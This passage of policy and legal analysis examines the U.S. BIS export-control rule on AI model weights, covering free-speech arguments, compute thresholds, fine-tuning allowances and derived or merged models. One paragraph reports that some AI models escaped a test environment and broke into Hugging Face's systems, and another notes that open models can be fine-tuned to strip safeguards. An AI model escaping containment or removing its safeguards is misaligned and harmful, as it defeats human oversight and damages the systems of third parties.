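The court later withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the dispute ended before it could rule again, so the opinion has no legal force. A similar ruling that does have legal force is the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit's *Peter D. Junger v. William Daley, United States Secretary of Commerce* (2000), which concerned the EAR's own encryption provisions. The appeals court rejected the district court's finding that source code was not expressive enough to be protected.

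The law professor Alan Rozenshtein makes the best case against extending this protection to weights. His *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (2024) answers a comment to NTIA, led by the Center for Democracy and Technology and Mozilla, which warned that export controls on publishing weights might violate the First Amendment. He argues that courts protected source code because people use it to explain ideas to each other, whereas weights are billions of numbers that even an expert can't understand by reading, and their main purpose is to make a machine do something. In his view, weights don't qualify as speech just because they contain information about the model. He borrows an example from the legal scholar Orin Kerr, who points out that a padlock isn't speech even though handing someone a padlock is an excellent way to show how it works.

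The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that represented Bernstein, takes the opposite view. It argues that courts recognized software as a way to convey knowledge as well as a tool, and that limits on access to AI models raise the same constitutional concerns as the old limits on encryption. It also says export controls are easy to abuse, especially when the government imposes them without clear standards.

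The argument for protection is strongest when it rests on the rights of the people who receive the weights. Researchers study weights directly, with computational tools, to learn how models work, and BIS counted such research among the benefits of publication. Rozenshtein accepts that restricting weights could violate users' rights if it kept them from using a model, as a ban on selling a video game would. He thinks this seldom matters because most people use models through the cloud, but cloud access isn't enough for researchers who need to examine the weights themselves.

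Rozenshtein has the better argument about weights as a form of communication, since the analogy with source code depends on people being able to read the code. But even if that argument prevailed, some challenges to a ban on publishing weights could survive. A ban could also be upheld even if weights were protected speech. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court accepted that a program for breaking DVD copy protection was speech, but still upheld an order against distributing it. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the status of weights unclear and recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing system regardless.

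BIS avoided most of this argument by exempting published weights. The diffusion rule never required a license to publish a model. It regulated private transfers, such as a sale of weights to one foreign company, and a free-speech challenge to those controls would have been much weaker.

### The same reasons in 2026

BIS's first factual premise may still hold, since even Kimi K3 was probably trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. Its second premise has weakened considerably. ComplexDiscovery reported in July 2026 that K3 scored within about three points of the strongest closed model on a widely used index, so open models were still behind then, but not by much. The absence of open models above 10^26 operations is therefore much less reassuring than it was in January 2025.

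Later evidence gives more support to BIS's view of the benefits. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to ComplexDiscovery, Hugging Face used an open model from China while containing the break-in, because the top closed models from American companies could not tell a defender from an attacker and would not analyze the evidence. This is one incident, but BIS had this kind of defensive use in mind.

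Companies also made the economic case that month. Nearly 200 startups asked the Trump administration not to ban Chinese open-weight models, saying a ban would raise their costs. A separate letter against "premature restrictions" on open models had 77 signatories within days, including Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Google. Many of them had money at stake. Nvidia, for example, sells the chips that people use to run these models. Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" but disputed the claim that openness reliably helps defenders more than attackers. He wanted safety testing for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

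There is much less evidence on misuse. NTIA found in 2024 that people could fine-tune an open model to remove its safeguards and then distribute the altered version freely, which limits the value of building safeguards in. It added that users can also get around some of the protections on closed models, through prompts or the fine-tuning services that developers offer. These findings show that such modification works, but not how often people do it for harmful purposes or how much more harm they cause than they could with a closed model.

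A 2023 policy brief led by Rishi Bommasani of Stanford found limited evidence of added danger from open models, relative to the alarm in the policy debate. ComplexDiscovery judged that by July 2026, data on what open models can do had grown faster than data on their risks. The earlier assessments by Bommasani's group and NTIA can't fill that gap because they considered the marginal risk of much weaker models. BIS's view that the benefits outweighed the risks could still be right for a model like K3, but the evidence it had in January 2025 is not enough to show that.

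## Did a closed model become exempt once open models caught up?

The rule had a second exemption, in Note 2 to ECCN 4E091, for closed models that open ones had overtaken. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reasoned in the preamble that people who want AI for dangerous purposes have no reason to steal a closed model when anyone can download a better open one. But the regulatory text compares how many operations went into training, not how capable the models are, so a closed model could be less capable than the best open one and still need a license.

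### How Note 2 works

Note 2 exempted any model trained with fewer operations than a certain number, here called the Note 2 number. Finding it takes three steps:

1. Identify the most advanced model that anyone has published.
2. Measure how capable it is, using "an aggregate of widely used benchmarks".
3. Work out how many operations it would take to train an equally capable model with the most efficient published methods.

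The exporter then compares its own model's training total with the Note 2 number. If that number is 3 × 10^26, a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations is exempt, but one trained with exactly 3 × 10^26 is not, because its total has to be lower. The comparison does not require running a benchmark on the closed model.

In practice, the threshold for closed models was 10^26 operations or the Note 2 number, whichever was higher, so the exemption made no difference until the Note 2 number passed 10^26. Suppose the number were 4 × 10^25. A closed model trained with less than that would already fall outside 4E091, which started at 10^26, and one trained with 1.5 × 10^26 would exceed the Note 2 number and not qualify for the exemption. BIS knew of no open model above 10^26 in January 2025, so the exemption probably released no models from control at first.

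The published model can come from any country. Note 2 uses the same definition of "published" as Note 1, so a Chinese company could raise the threshold for American exporters by posting a model online that took enough computation to train.

The third step concerns a hypothetical training run, not the one that produced the open model. In its October 2025 data, Epoch AI estimated that training DeepSeek-V3 took 3.4 × 10^24 operations, less than a tenth of the 3.8 × 10^25 used for Llama 3.1 405B. Yet DeepSeek-V3 scored higher on Epoch's capabilities index, 132.3 to 128.1. Once DeepSeek had described its methods publicly, a developer could match Llama 3.1 405B with far less computing than Llama's training had used.

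The Note 2 number therefore could not normally be much higher than the number of operations used to train the best open model, as long as the developer had published its methods. If the developer released the weights but kept some of its methods secret, outsiders might need more operations to match the model, and the Note 2 number could be higher.

BIS also accounted for improvements in published methods. Note 2 says that, to provide certainty, the number "should not decrease with algorithmic improvements". Suppose the number had reached 1.5 × 10^26 operations, and a company was exporting a model trained with 1.2 × 10^26. If a laboratory then published methods that were 2.5 times as efficient, the gain that Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* reports, matching the best open model would take only 6 × 10^25 operations. The number would still be 1.5 × 10^26, so the company could go on exporting.

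That sentence probably means that the number could rise or stay where it was. A more generous reading would ignore algorithmic improvements altogether. An exporter would then ask how much computing the older methods would need to match each new open model, and a strong open model trained with little computing could raise the number a lot. But this reading gives the words "most efficient" published methods little meaning, and BIS wrote only that the number should not fall.

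### Who would have worked out the number

BIS gave exporters two ways to establish that a model was exempt. They could classify it themselves, relying on BIS guidance or on technical opinions from the Department of Energy and the U.S. AI Safety Institute, a government body that evaluated advanced models. Or they could send BIS a classification request under sections 748.1 and 748.3 of the EAR.

In the preamble, BIS wrote as if the institute and the department would decide which open model was the most powerful. The regulatory text doesn't require them to do so, but it allowed an exporter to use their opinions "should such opinions have been published". It is unclear whether they published any, or whether BIS issued guidance of its own. BIS announced the rescission before exporters had to comply, so no exporter needed the opinions or the guidance.

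If the rule had stayed in force, the lack of an official number would have been a serious problem. A company knows how many operations it used to train its own model, but the Note 2 number depends on a choice of benchmarks, a judgment about which methods are most efficient, and an estimate for a training run nobody has carried out. Without guidance, a careful company would have had to ask BIS, even if it was fairly sure of the answer. The number also mattered to developers who fine-tuned open models, because BIS used it in setting their allowance.

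A favorable classification should have lasted, since the threshold was not supposed to fall, but it applied only to the version of the model that BIS had classified. If the threshold was 2 × 10^26 operations and a company's exempt model had used 1.8 × 10^26, fine-tuning it with another 3 × 10^25 would bring the total to 2.1 × 10^26, and the company would need a license for the new version. An unfavorable classification could go out of date as soon as someone published a better open model.

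### The preamble compared capability, and the text compared operations

On page 4554 BIS wrote that it would not require a license for closed models "less powerful than the most powerful open-weight model". On the next page it repeated this and then paraphrased Note 2, as though the two tests were the same, which is true only if a model trained with more computation is always more capable. The paraphrase also leaves out the efficient methods and the promise that the number would not fall.

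Suppose a laboratory publishes a model that beats every closed model, along with a paper explaining how it trained the model with 2 × 10^25 operations. An American company has an older closed model trained with 3 × 10^26. Under the preamble, the American model is exempt. Note 2 gives closed models less relief when the open model took less compute to train. Unless an earlier open model had already pushed the open-model compute figure higher, that figure is at most about 2 × 10^25, so the threshold stays at 10^26 and the company still needs a license.

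The mismatch can also work in the exporter's favor. Suppose a developer using published methods would need 3 × 10^26 operations to match the best open model. A closed developer with better, secret methods uses 2 × 10^26 and gets a more capable model than the open one. Note 2 exempts the closed model, although it might be the most capable in the world and the kind BIS wanted to control. This is plausible because BIS itself had written that closed developers had such methods.

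A test based on operations has some advantages. Developers can check their totals against their own records, whereas a benchmark test would reward a company for making its model look weak, for example by testing it badly. Note 2 also fits the rest of 4E091, which uses operations. But BIS had justified the exemption by what a thief would gain from stealing a model, and that depends on what the model can do, not on how many operations went into training it. Because the regulatory text is the law, an exporter could not safely have relied on the preamble's more generous version.

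The mismatch could be especially large for derived models, because a small model trained on a much stronger model's outputs might have some of the stronger model's training operations counted toward its own total without gaining all of the stronger model's ability.

### DeepSeek-R1 was the first test

DeepSeek published R1, its first major reasoning model, on January 20, 2025, five days after the rule appeared in the Federal Register. Epoch AI estimates that training it took 4.0 × 10^24 operations, 4% of the threshold. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap between each open model's release and the date a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. For R1 the gap was 130 days, dating back to OpenAI's release of o1-preview.

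R1 therefore came close to the best closed models with a very small fraction of the computing BIS had associated with the next generation. It is best compared with xAI's Grok 3, which came out a month later. By October 2025, Epoch had lowered its estimate of Grok 3's training computation from 4.6 × 10^26 to 3.5 × 10^26 operations, still well above the threshold. On Epoch's index, an updated version of R1 from May 2025 scored 139.6 and the beta version of Grok 3 scored 138.0.

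If those scores are right, the preamble's test would have exempted Grok 3, but Note 2 would not have. The Note 2 number would have reached 10^26 only if DeepSeek's published methods had left out enough to make R1 25 times harder for others to match. For Note 2 to exempt Grok 3, R1 would have had to be nearly 90 times harder to match.

The 1.6-point lead is too small to show that R1 was the better model. The scores are also for the May update, which DeepSeek released after BIS had announced the rescission, so R1 did not put Grok 3 in this position while the rule stood. Still, within days a developer showed that a strong open model can be trained with far fewer than 10^26 operations.

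### The two tests in late 2026

Open models have stayed within months of closed ones since then. On December 3, 2026, the best open model in Raschka's comparison was Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337. The best closed model available to the public, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The first closed model to reach Kimi's level, Claude Fable 5.1, had done so 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

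Other measurements give a wider range. Epoch AI put the average gap at three months in October 2025, and in May 2026 it put the average gap since January at four months, or 8 points on its index. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on LessWrong, used 17 benchmarks and found a gap of 4 to 6 months on public ones but 8 to 10 months on private ones. BIS's phrase "widely used benchmarks" would probably favor public benchmarks, which would help open models because the gap is smaller there.

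These sources also disagree about when open models came closest. The LessWrong post found the smallest gap around the release of R1, and the AI newsletter Interconnects expected Kimi K3 to be the closest since then. In Raschka's data, Llama 3.1 405B was the closest of the three at release, at 71 days behind, followed by K3 at 95 and R1 at 130. Comparing gaps over time is difficult partly because tests go out of date. Raschka chose an index with a common scale because the tests behind Artificial Analysis's better-known index change between versions, and the research firm SemiAnalysis divides its comparison into eras.

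Under the preamble's test, a gap of three months would have exempted many models. No publicly available closed model had matched K3.1 Pro's score before September 1, 2026. Once Moonshot published the weights on November 4, every closed model released before September 1 would have been exempt, however much computing its training had used. Stronger models that companies had not released would have remained controlled.

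For the newest models, the answer would have depended on the choice of benchmarks. Willison (2026) and Raschka used different indexes from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. On the index Willison cited in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Kimi scored 55 and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 53, so Fable 5.1 would have been exempt. On the index Raschka used, Fable 5.1 scored at least as high as Kimi, so it would not have been "less powerful" and would have needed a license if its training had passed 10^26 operations.

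The outcome is very different under Note 2. The table uses Epoch AI's figures to compare three closed models with open models that outscored them. It assumes the open models' developers published enough of their methods to keep the Note 2 number at or below 10^26.

| Closed model | Estimated operations | Open model with a higher score | Its estimated operations | Preamble's test | Regulatory text |
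|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | 3.5 × 10^26 | DeepSeek-R1, May 2025 version (139.6 to 138.0) | 4.0 × 10^24 | Exempt | Controlled |
| Grok 4 | 5.0 × 10^26 | Kimi K2.5 (148.2 to 147.4) | 5.8 × 10^24 | Exempt | Controlled |
| GPT-5 | 6.6 × 10^25 | Kimi K2.6 (151.6 to 150.0) | No estimate | Exempt | Below 10^26 |

The operation counts are estimates of uneven quality. Epoch AI labels its figures for Grok 4 and GPT-5 speculative and its figure for Kimi K2.5 likely. Grok 4 would fall below 10^26 operations only if Epoch's estimate were more than five times too high. The scores are less certain, because the margins of error overlap in both rows from Epoch's May 2026 data.

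The Note 2 number is probably still below 10^26, in which case Note 2 would exempt nobody even now. This is uncertain because the number depends on the newest open models, whose training totals are not public. Moonshot did not disclose how many tokens or hours of computing it used to pre-train Kimi K3, according to 华尔街见闻's Chinese article *一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练*. K3 probably took fewer than 10^26 operations, as did K3.1 Pro if it is about as large.

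Publishing a more heavily trained model wouldn't necessarily change this, because an open model raises the Note 2 number only if it is the best one available and nobody has published a way to match it with less compute. When xAI released the weights of Grok 2, Elon Musk said that those of Grok 3 would follow in about six months, according to The Decoder's *xAI has released Grok 2 as an open model*. Grok 3 would escape control on publication, under Note 1, but it would not raise the Note 2 number, because by then it would be neither the most advanced open model nor an example of the most efficient methods.

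The preamble's test can miss the abilities BIS was most worried about because it averages across benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months in October 2026, longer than the four months it had found for general capability in May. A closed model could therefore score below the best open model overall and still be better at breaking into computers. Someone planning cyberattacks would have a good reason to steal it, though BIS had assumed that such a person would settle for an open model they could download for free.

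## When did a model built on published weights become controlled?

If a company downloaded published weights, trained them further and kept the new weights private, the basic exemption for published models didn't cover them. In the second sentence of Note 1 to ECCN 4E091, BIS exempted models derived from published ones unless the additional training exceeded a limit. That limit, here called the allowance, was 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25 percent of "the training 'operations' defined in Note 2", whichever was higher.

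BIS wrote in the preamble that people may need to fine-tune open models "for beneficial uses", and that a "relatively small amount" of further training would not bring a model under control. The allowance was large by most standards. Ten thousand chips, each sustaining 10^15 operations a second, would take 29 days to perform 2.5 × 10^25 operations, which is about two-thirds of the computing Meta used to pre-train Llama 3.1 405B.

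The allowance makes most sense for open models larger than any that BIS knew of in January 2025. Suppose the best open model took 2 × 10^26 operations to train, and no published method can match it with fewer. The Note 2 number, which is the operations needed to match the best published model by the most efficient published methods, is then 2 × 10^26. A hospital group in Boston spends an afternoon fine-tuning the model on its own records and wants to copy the result to a clinic in Mexico. The fine-tuning raises the total slightly above 2 × 10^26, so Note 2 does not exempt the new model. Without the allowance, the hospital group would need a license for a model almost identical to one that anyone can download. The allowance would let it add up to 5 × 10^25 operations before it needed a license.

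### What had to be true before a license was needed

An unpublished model built on published weights fell under 4E091 only if it met all of these conditions:

1. Its total, meaning the published model's training plus everything since, was 10^26 operations or more.
2. The additional training was more than the allowance.
3. The total was not below the Note 2 number.

Exceeding the allowance did not by itself bring a model under control. Notes 1 and 2 only removed models from 4E091, so a model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations in total was outside the entry, however many of them came from fine-tuning. The table gives some examples.

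| Published model | Additional training | Total | Note 2 number | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.8 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^25 | 6.8 × 10^25 | 9 × 10^25 | Not controlled: total below 10^26 |
| 9 × 10^25 | 2 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^26 | 9 × 10^25 | Not controlled: within the allowance |
| 9 × 10^25 | 4 × 10^25 | 1.3 × 10^26 | 9 × 10^25 | Controlled |
| 9 × 10^25 | 4 × 10^25 | 1.3 × 10^26 | 1.5 × 10^26 | Not controlled: total below the Note 2 number |

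The published model in the top row is the size of Llama 3.1 405B. Its new developer exceeded the allowance, but the resulting model was not controlled because the total was too low. In the controlled case, a quarter of the Note 2 number is 2.25 × 10^25, so the allowance is the higher figure of 2.5 × 10^25, which the developer exceeded.

A company that trained a closed model from scratch with 1.1 × 10^26 operations would have needed a license in the same situation, even though the fine-tuned model with the same total did not. This difference follows from BIS's reasoning about open models. Most of the computation behind the fine-tuned model went into weights that were already published, so controlling the model would protect only what the last 2 × 10^25 operations added.

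### When the allowance made a difference

The fixed limit of 2.5 × 10^25 operations on additional training makes no difference for a published model trained with fewer than 7.5 × 10^25 operations, because a developer would have to exceed that limit to reach the 10^26 total at which 4E091 applies. For example, adding 2.5 × 10^25 operations to a published model trained with 7 × 10^25 brings the total to only 9.5 × 10^25. Reaching 10^26 would require adding 3 × 10^25, which is over the limit.

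A higher Note 2 number does not change this. If it rose to 2 × 10^26, the allowance would rise to 5 × 10^25, but a derived model would need a total of at least 2 × 10^26 operations to be controlled. The allowance could therefore matter only if the published model supplied at least 1.5 × 10^26 operations. In general, the allowance can matter only if the published model has at least three-quarters of the operations at which control begins.

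No open model known in January 2025 was close to 7.5 × 10^25 operations. Llama 3.1 405B, the largest with a published estimate, was at about half that. In practice, then, anyone could keep training an existing open model privately, without its weights becoming controlled, until the total reached 10^26. For DeepSeek-V3, which Epoch AI put at 3.4 × 10^24 operations, that meant adding about 28 times as much computing as DeepSeek had used. This is hard to call a relatively small amount, but it was consistent with the treatment of closed models, which were also uncontrolled up to 10^26.

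The allowance still had a practical use, because a developer that added less than 2.5 × 10^25 operations could rely on its own records. It didn't need to work out the Note 2 number or find out how much training the published model had received, which its makers might never have disclosed.

### 2 × 10^25 or 2.5 × 10^25?

BIS gave the fixed part of the allowance as 2 × 10^25 operations on page 4555 of the preamble, but the legally binding figure was 2.5 × 10^25, in the regulatory text on page 4579.

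The difference could have mattered to a developer starting from a large model. Suppose the Note 2 number is 9 × 10^25 and a developer adds 2.3 × 10^25 operations to a published model trained with 9 × 10^25, for a total of 1.13 × 10^26. Under the regulatory text, the addition is within the allowance. Under the preamble, the allowance would be a quarter of the Note 2 number, or 2.25 × 10^25, and the model would be controlled. The two versions can lead to different results only if the published model was trained with at least 7.5 × 10^25 operations, so the mistake affected no open model known at the time.

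BIS does not seem to have corrected it. The Federal Register's online record for the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) rule listed no corrections as of July 2026. BIS did correct a different AI export rule in February 2025. That correction, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), fixed a chip license requirement that BIS had added on January 16.

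The regulatory figure also fits the rest of the allowance. It is exactly a quarter of 10^26, and the other part is a quarter of the Note 2 number, so a developer could always add a quarter of whatever threshold was in force for closed models. The preamble's figure breaks this pattern and was probably a typing error or a leftover from an earlier draft.

### Which "Note 2"?

The 25 percent is harder to interpret, because BIS wrote only "Note 2" and 4E091 has two notes with that number. Technical Note 2 explains how to count a model's training operations. The Note 2 that follows Note 1 exempts closed models that open ones have overtaken.

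If BIS meant the exemption, the allowance is a quarter of the Note 2 number. If it meant Technical Note 2, the allowance is a quarter of a model's own training operations, presumably the derived model's total.

Take a published model of 9 × 10^25 operations, add 2.8 × 10^25, and assume the Note 2 number is 9 × 10^25. The total is 1.18 × 10^26:

- A quarter of the Note 2 number is 2.25 × 10^25. The fixed limit of 2.5 × 10^25 is higher, so it applies, and the model is controlled.
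- A quarter of the model's own total is 2.95 × 10^25. The addition is smaller than that, so the model is free.

The 25 percent could also refer to the published model's operations alone. That reading again gives 2.25 × 10^25, and the model is controlled.

The gap grows with the size of the published model. Suppose xAI had released the weights of Grok 3, which Epoch AI estimates took 3.5 × 10^26 operations to train, and the Note 2 number had stayed below 10^26 because other open models were better and took less compute to train. If the allowance depended on the Note 2 number, a developer fine-tuning Grok 3 privately could have added 2.5 × 10^25 operations. If it depended on the model's own total, the developer could have added about 1.2 × 10^26, which is more than the 10^26 operations above which a model trained from scratch was controlled.

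The argument for Technical Note 2 relies on the word "defined", because BIS defined "operations" in that note, while the exemption describes a number of operations without defining the term. Measuring further training against the model's own total would also be a natural way to judge whether the amount was relatively small.

The argument that "Note 2" means the exemption is better. BIS headed the other note "Technical Note 2", and the plain Note 2 comes directly after Note 1. In the preamble, BIS mentioned "the training 'operations' defined in Note 2" and, two sentences later, used "Note 2 to the ECCN" for the exemption. The figure 2.5 × 10^25 is also a quarter of 10^26, which supports the same reading. The two parts of the allowance fit together if it was a share of the threshold in force, but a share of each model's own total has no particular connection to 2.5 × 10^25.

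*The Parting Blow*, a summary by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, also treats the 25 percent as referring to open models, but describes it as a share of the operations "used to train the most advanced open-weight model". This differs somewhat from the Note 2 number. If the best open model took 2 × 10^26 operations and published methods could now match it with 1.2 × 10^26, the firm's version would give an allowance of 5 × 10^25. The regulatory text would give 3 × 10^25, unless the Note 2 number had previously been higher, since that number cannot fall.

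A cautious developer could have used a quarter of the Note 2 number without worrying much about the alternative, a quarter of the model's total. Models with totals below the Note 2 number were already exempt. For all other models, a quarter of the total is at least a quarter of the Note 2 number, so any model that passed the test based on the Note 2 number would also have passed the one based on its total.

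### Chains of derived models

Developers often build on models that were derived from other models. Moonshot AI published Kimi K2, trained it further to make Kimi K2.5, and published that too. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes models made by training the 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Apertus 1.0 in four more stages, mainly to add images and audio.

BIS did not explain how to count the additional training when several developers build on a model in turn. The answer seems to depend on what each developer published. Suppose somebody publishes a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations. Three companies then train it further, each starting from the previous version and adding 2 × 10^25 operations. The table shows the additional training since the last published version, assuming the allowance stays at 2.5 × 10^25.

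| Version | Total | Each earlier version published | Only the original published |
|---|---|---|---|
| First company's | 1.1 × 10^26 | 2 × 10^25: not controlled | 2 × 10^25: not controlled |
| Second company's | 1.3 × 10^26 | 2 × 10^25: not controlled | 4 × 10^25: controlled |
| Third company's | 1.5 × 10^26 | 2 × 10^25: not controlled | 6 × 10^25: controlled |

If each company publishes its version before the next begins, every company starts from a published model and stays within the allowance, so the total can rise indefinitely. Note 1 requires only that a model derive from a published one. The third company's model meets that requirement through the second company's version, even though it also derives from the original and has 6 × 10^25 operations of training on top of that. The preamble supports this reading, since BIS described the additional operations there as ones "applied to"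 published parameters. It would also make little sense to count training whose results anyone can download.

If the companies share their versions privately, the second company's count should include the first company's training. The first company's version is not controlled, but it isn't published either, so it can't serve as a new starting point. BIS's method of counting also includes all subsequent training, whoever carries it out. If the second company could count only the 2 × 10^25 operations it added itself, a single developer could split a long training run into short ones and never exceed the allowance.

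In a private chain, the second company therefore had to know what training the first one had done, but nothing in 4E091 required the first company to tell it. If the first company later published its version, the second company's additional training would from then on be 2 × 10^25 operations, and its model would no longer need a license.

Developers do not always disclose what a model was built on. Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, did not mention in its March 2026 launch announcement for Composer 2 that the model was built on Kimi K2.5. A developer noticed an internal identifier in Cursor's server responses, according to Particle.news' *Cursor Confirms Composer 2 Built on Moonshot’s Kimi K2.5 After Community Discovery*. Cursor then confirmed the model's origin, and a co-founder acknowledged that leaving it out had been a mistake. Moonshot, Kimi's developer, said the use was authorized.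 A company that received such weights without this history could have thought the model was trained from scratch, or built on a different base, and done the wrong calculation.

### How much computing do real fine-tunes use?

Ordinary fine-tuning uses a tiny part of the allowance. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on a billion tokens takes about 4.2 × 10^20 operations by BIS's formula, or roughly 1/60,000 of 2.5 × 10^25.

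Even a major extension of an open model would usually fit within the allowance. Apertus's developers would have needed about 60 trillion tokens to use up the allowance on its 70-billion-parameter version. By comparison, *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) reports 30 trillion tokens for the whole pre-training of one new model and 48 trillion for another.

The largest runs on open models are different, and Cursor's are the best documented. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), by Cursor's research team, describes two phases of work on Kimi K2.5. The team first continued pre-training on a large, mostly code dataset, then used reinforcement learning on coding tasks.

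The report on Composer 2 does not give a total in operations, but Cursor has disclosed what share of the computing came from the base model, which is enough for an estimate:

1. Kimi K2's pre-training took about 3.0 × 10^24 operations, counting only its 32 billion active parameters.
2. Kimi K2.5 added 15 trillion tokens of text and images, according to the online reference site AgentWiki. That is another 2.9 × 10^24, for a total of 5.9 × 10^24. Epoch AI's own estimate for K2.5 is almost the same, at 5.8 × 10^24.
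3. Lee Robinson, a vice president at Cursor, said that roughly a quarter of Composer 2's computing came from the Kimi base. The whole model therefore took about 2.3 × 10^25 operations, of which Cursor added 1.8 × 10^25.
4. For Composer 2.5, released in May 2026, the product page Cursor's *Composer* puts the company's own training at 85 percent. That gives a total of 3.9 × 10^25 and an addition of 3.3 × 10^25.

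Composer 2 would have been within the allowance. Composer 2.5 would have exceeded it but remained uncontrolled, because its total training compute was well below 10^26 operations. The same amount of extra training on a published model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations would have produced a controlled model, unless the Note 2 number was above the new total.

These figures are rough because Cursor did not define "compute" and may have measured something other than operations, such as time on its chips. Its figure may also include the computing the model used to generate its attempts during reinforcement learning. BIS did not clearly say to count those operations, and excluding them would make Cursor's additions smaller. Evidence from other companies is scarce. Digital Applied (2026) called Robinson's split the first public number for a model built this way.

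A developer can also reset its count of training operations by starting again from the published weights, as Cursor appears to have done with Composer 2.5. According to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, the company built the model on the same Kimi K2.5 checkpoint as Composer 2. If it did start again from that checkpoint, the operations used to train Composer 2 do not count toward Composer 2.5's total.

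Frequent updates can also make it awkward to keep a count. Cursor also trains Composer on how real users respond to it, and releases improved versions several times a day. Under Technical Note 2, each version would have a slightly higher total than the last. A company working this way near the allowance would have needed a running tally, and might have had to stop copying new versions to its foreign servers partway through a week.

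The estimated amount of computing Cursor added nearly doubled between Composer 2 and Composer 2.5, about two months apart, and two more doublings would have taken it past 10^26 operations. Instead, Cursor announced that it was training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much total computing. If the comparison is with Composer 2.5, the total is about 3.9 × 10^26 operations. A model trained from scratch gets no allowance, so the new model would have fallen under 4E091 if its developers did not publish its weights, unless the Note 2 number had risen above that total.

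Newer open models have more active parameters, so training them further uses up the allowance in fewer tokens. With Kimi K3's 104 billion active parameters, a developer would reach 2.5 × 10^25 operations after about 40 trillion tokens, compared with 130 trillion for Kimi K2.5. Yicai Global's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* reported that Moonshot's license lets developers modify and fine-tune K3. The legal software company Harvey has already used K3 to make Tenet, a specialized model for long pieces of legal work. Harvey didn't say how much computing it used, but it is very unlikely to have needed 40 trillion tokens. Harvey could have exported Tenet under the allowance without knowing how much computing was used to train K3, which is undisclosed.

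Further training can greatly improve a model while staying well below the threshold. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line tasks, Cursor's Composer 2.5 scored 69.3 percent, compared with 69.4 percent for Anthropic's closed model Opus 4.7 and 82.7 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Cursor trained Composer to that level in its specialty with about 40 percent of the operations at which control began. A developer could have used a similar number of operations to train an open model to break into computer systems, without needing a license under 4E091 to send the weights abroad.

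## Did modifying a closed model take it out of control?

Modifying a closed model generally did not take it out of control, because Technical Note 2 to ECCN 4E091 added all later training to the model's count of operations and subtracted nothing. Note 1 exempted only models derived from published weights. A modified version of a controlled closed model could therefore leave control only if its developer published it, or if open models improved enough to raise the Note 2 threshold above its total.

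The examples here start from a closed American model with a trillion parameters, trained on about 33 trillion tokens. By the rule's formula, its training took 2 × 10^26 operations. The examples assume that the Note 2 number is below 10^26, so Note 2 exempts nothing.

| Modification | Operations counted | Did BIS address it? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on 10 billion tokens | 2.0006 × 10^26 | Yes, in Technical Note 2 | Controlled |
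| Quantization from 16 bits to 4 | 2 × 10^26 | Only in a note on foreign-made models | Controlled |
| Pruning 60 percent of the weights | 2 × 10^26 | Not by name | Controlled |
| Merging with a fine-tuned copy of itself | Slightly over 2 × 10^26 | Not by name | Controlled |
| Adapter file shipped alone | Depends on whether the original's training counts | Not by name | Unclear |

### Fine-tuning and compression

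Fine-tuning the model on 10 billion tokens of legal documents takes 6 × 10^22 operations, which barely changes the total. In Technical Note 2, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) listed fine-tuning as training that counts toward that total, so the new weights needed a license, as the old ones did.

Quantization, which stores each weight less precisely, probably did not take a closed model out of control. A trillion weights fill two terabytes at 16 bits each but only half a terabyte at 4 bits, and the rounding takes very little computing. An exporter could argue that the new file no longer contains the model's "parameters", which Technical Note 1 defines as "any value learned during training", because a rounded number is not quite the number that training produced. This argument is weak because the rounded numbers still come from a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, and BIS did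 not treat quantization as removing a model from control when it wrote the rule for foreign-made models.

Pruning removes the weights that contribute least to a model's answers. If the developer removes 60 percent of the model's trillion weights, the total is still 2 × 10^26 operations, because the training run used all trillion, and the removed weights helped determine the values of those that remain. Putting the remaining 400 billion into the formula 6ND gives 8 × 10^25, which would be below the threshold, but this misuses the formula, which BIS offered as a way to count the operations that training required. Developers often retrain a pruned model for a while to recover some of its lost performance, which adds to the count.

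### Merging could bring a model under control

Merging combines two or more models into one, often by averaging their corresponding weights. It works best with models that have the same architecture and started from the same base. If the developer averages the example model with a fine-tuned copy of itself, the training compute for the merged model includes the original 2 × 10^26 operations plus those used for fine-tuning.

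Counting the shared training twice would make little sense. BIS ruled out such double counting in Technical Note 3, on models that generate training data, and the same principle fits here.

Merging could create a controlled model from two uncontrolled ones. Suppose two teams start from the same closed model, trained with 5 × 10^25 operations, and each adds 3 × 10^25 of its own. Each team's model has a total of 8 × 10^25, so neither needs a license. If the teams average their two models, the merged model's total includes the shared base and both teams' additions, which comes to 1.1 × 10^26. On the most natural reading of Technical Note 2, the merged model falls under 4E091.

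Merging with an open model is a harder case, because Note 1 exempts models "derived from" published ones if the additional training stays within the allowance. Suppose a company takes a published model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations and privately trains it for another 1.1 × 10^26, far beyond the allowance. It then averages the resulting weights with the published ones. Averaging involves no training, so the company could claim that the merged model derives from a published one with no additional operations. The preamble's phrase about operations "applied to" published parameters gives this claim some support.

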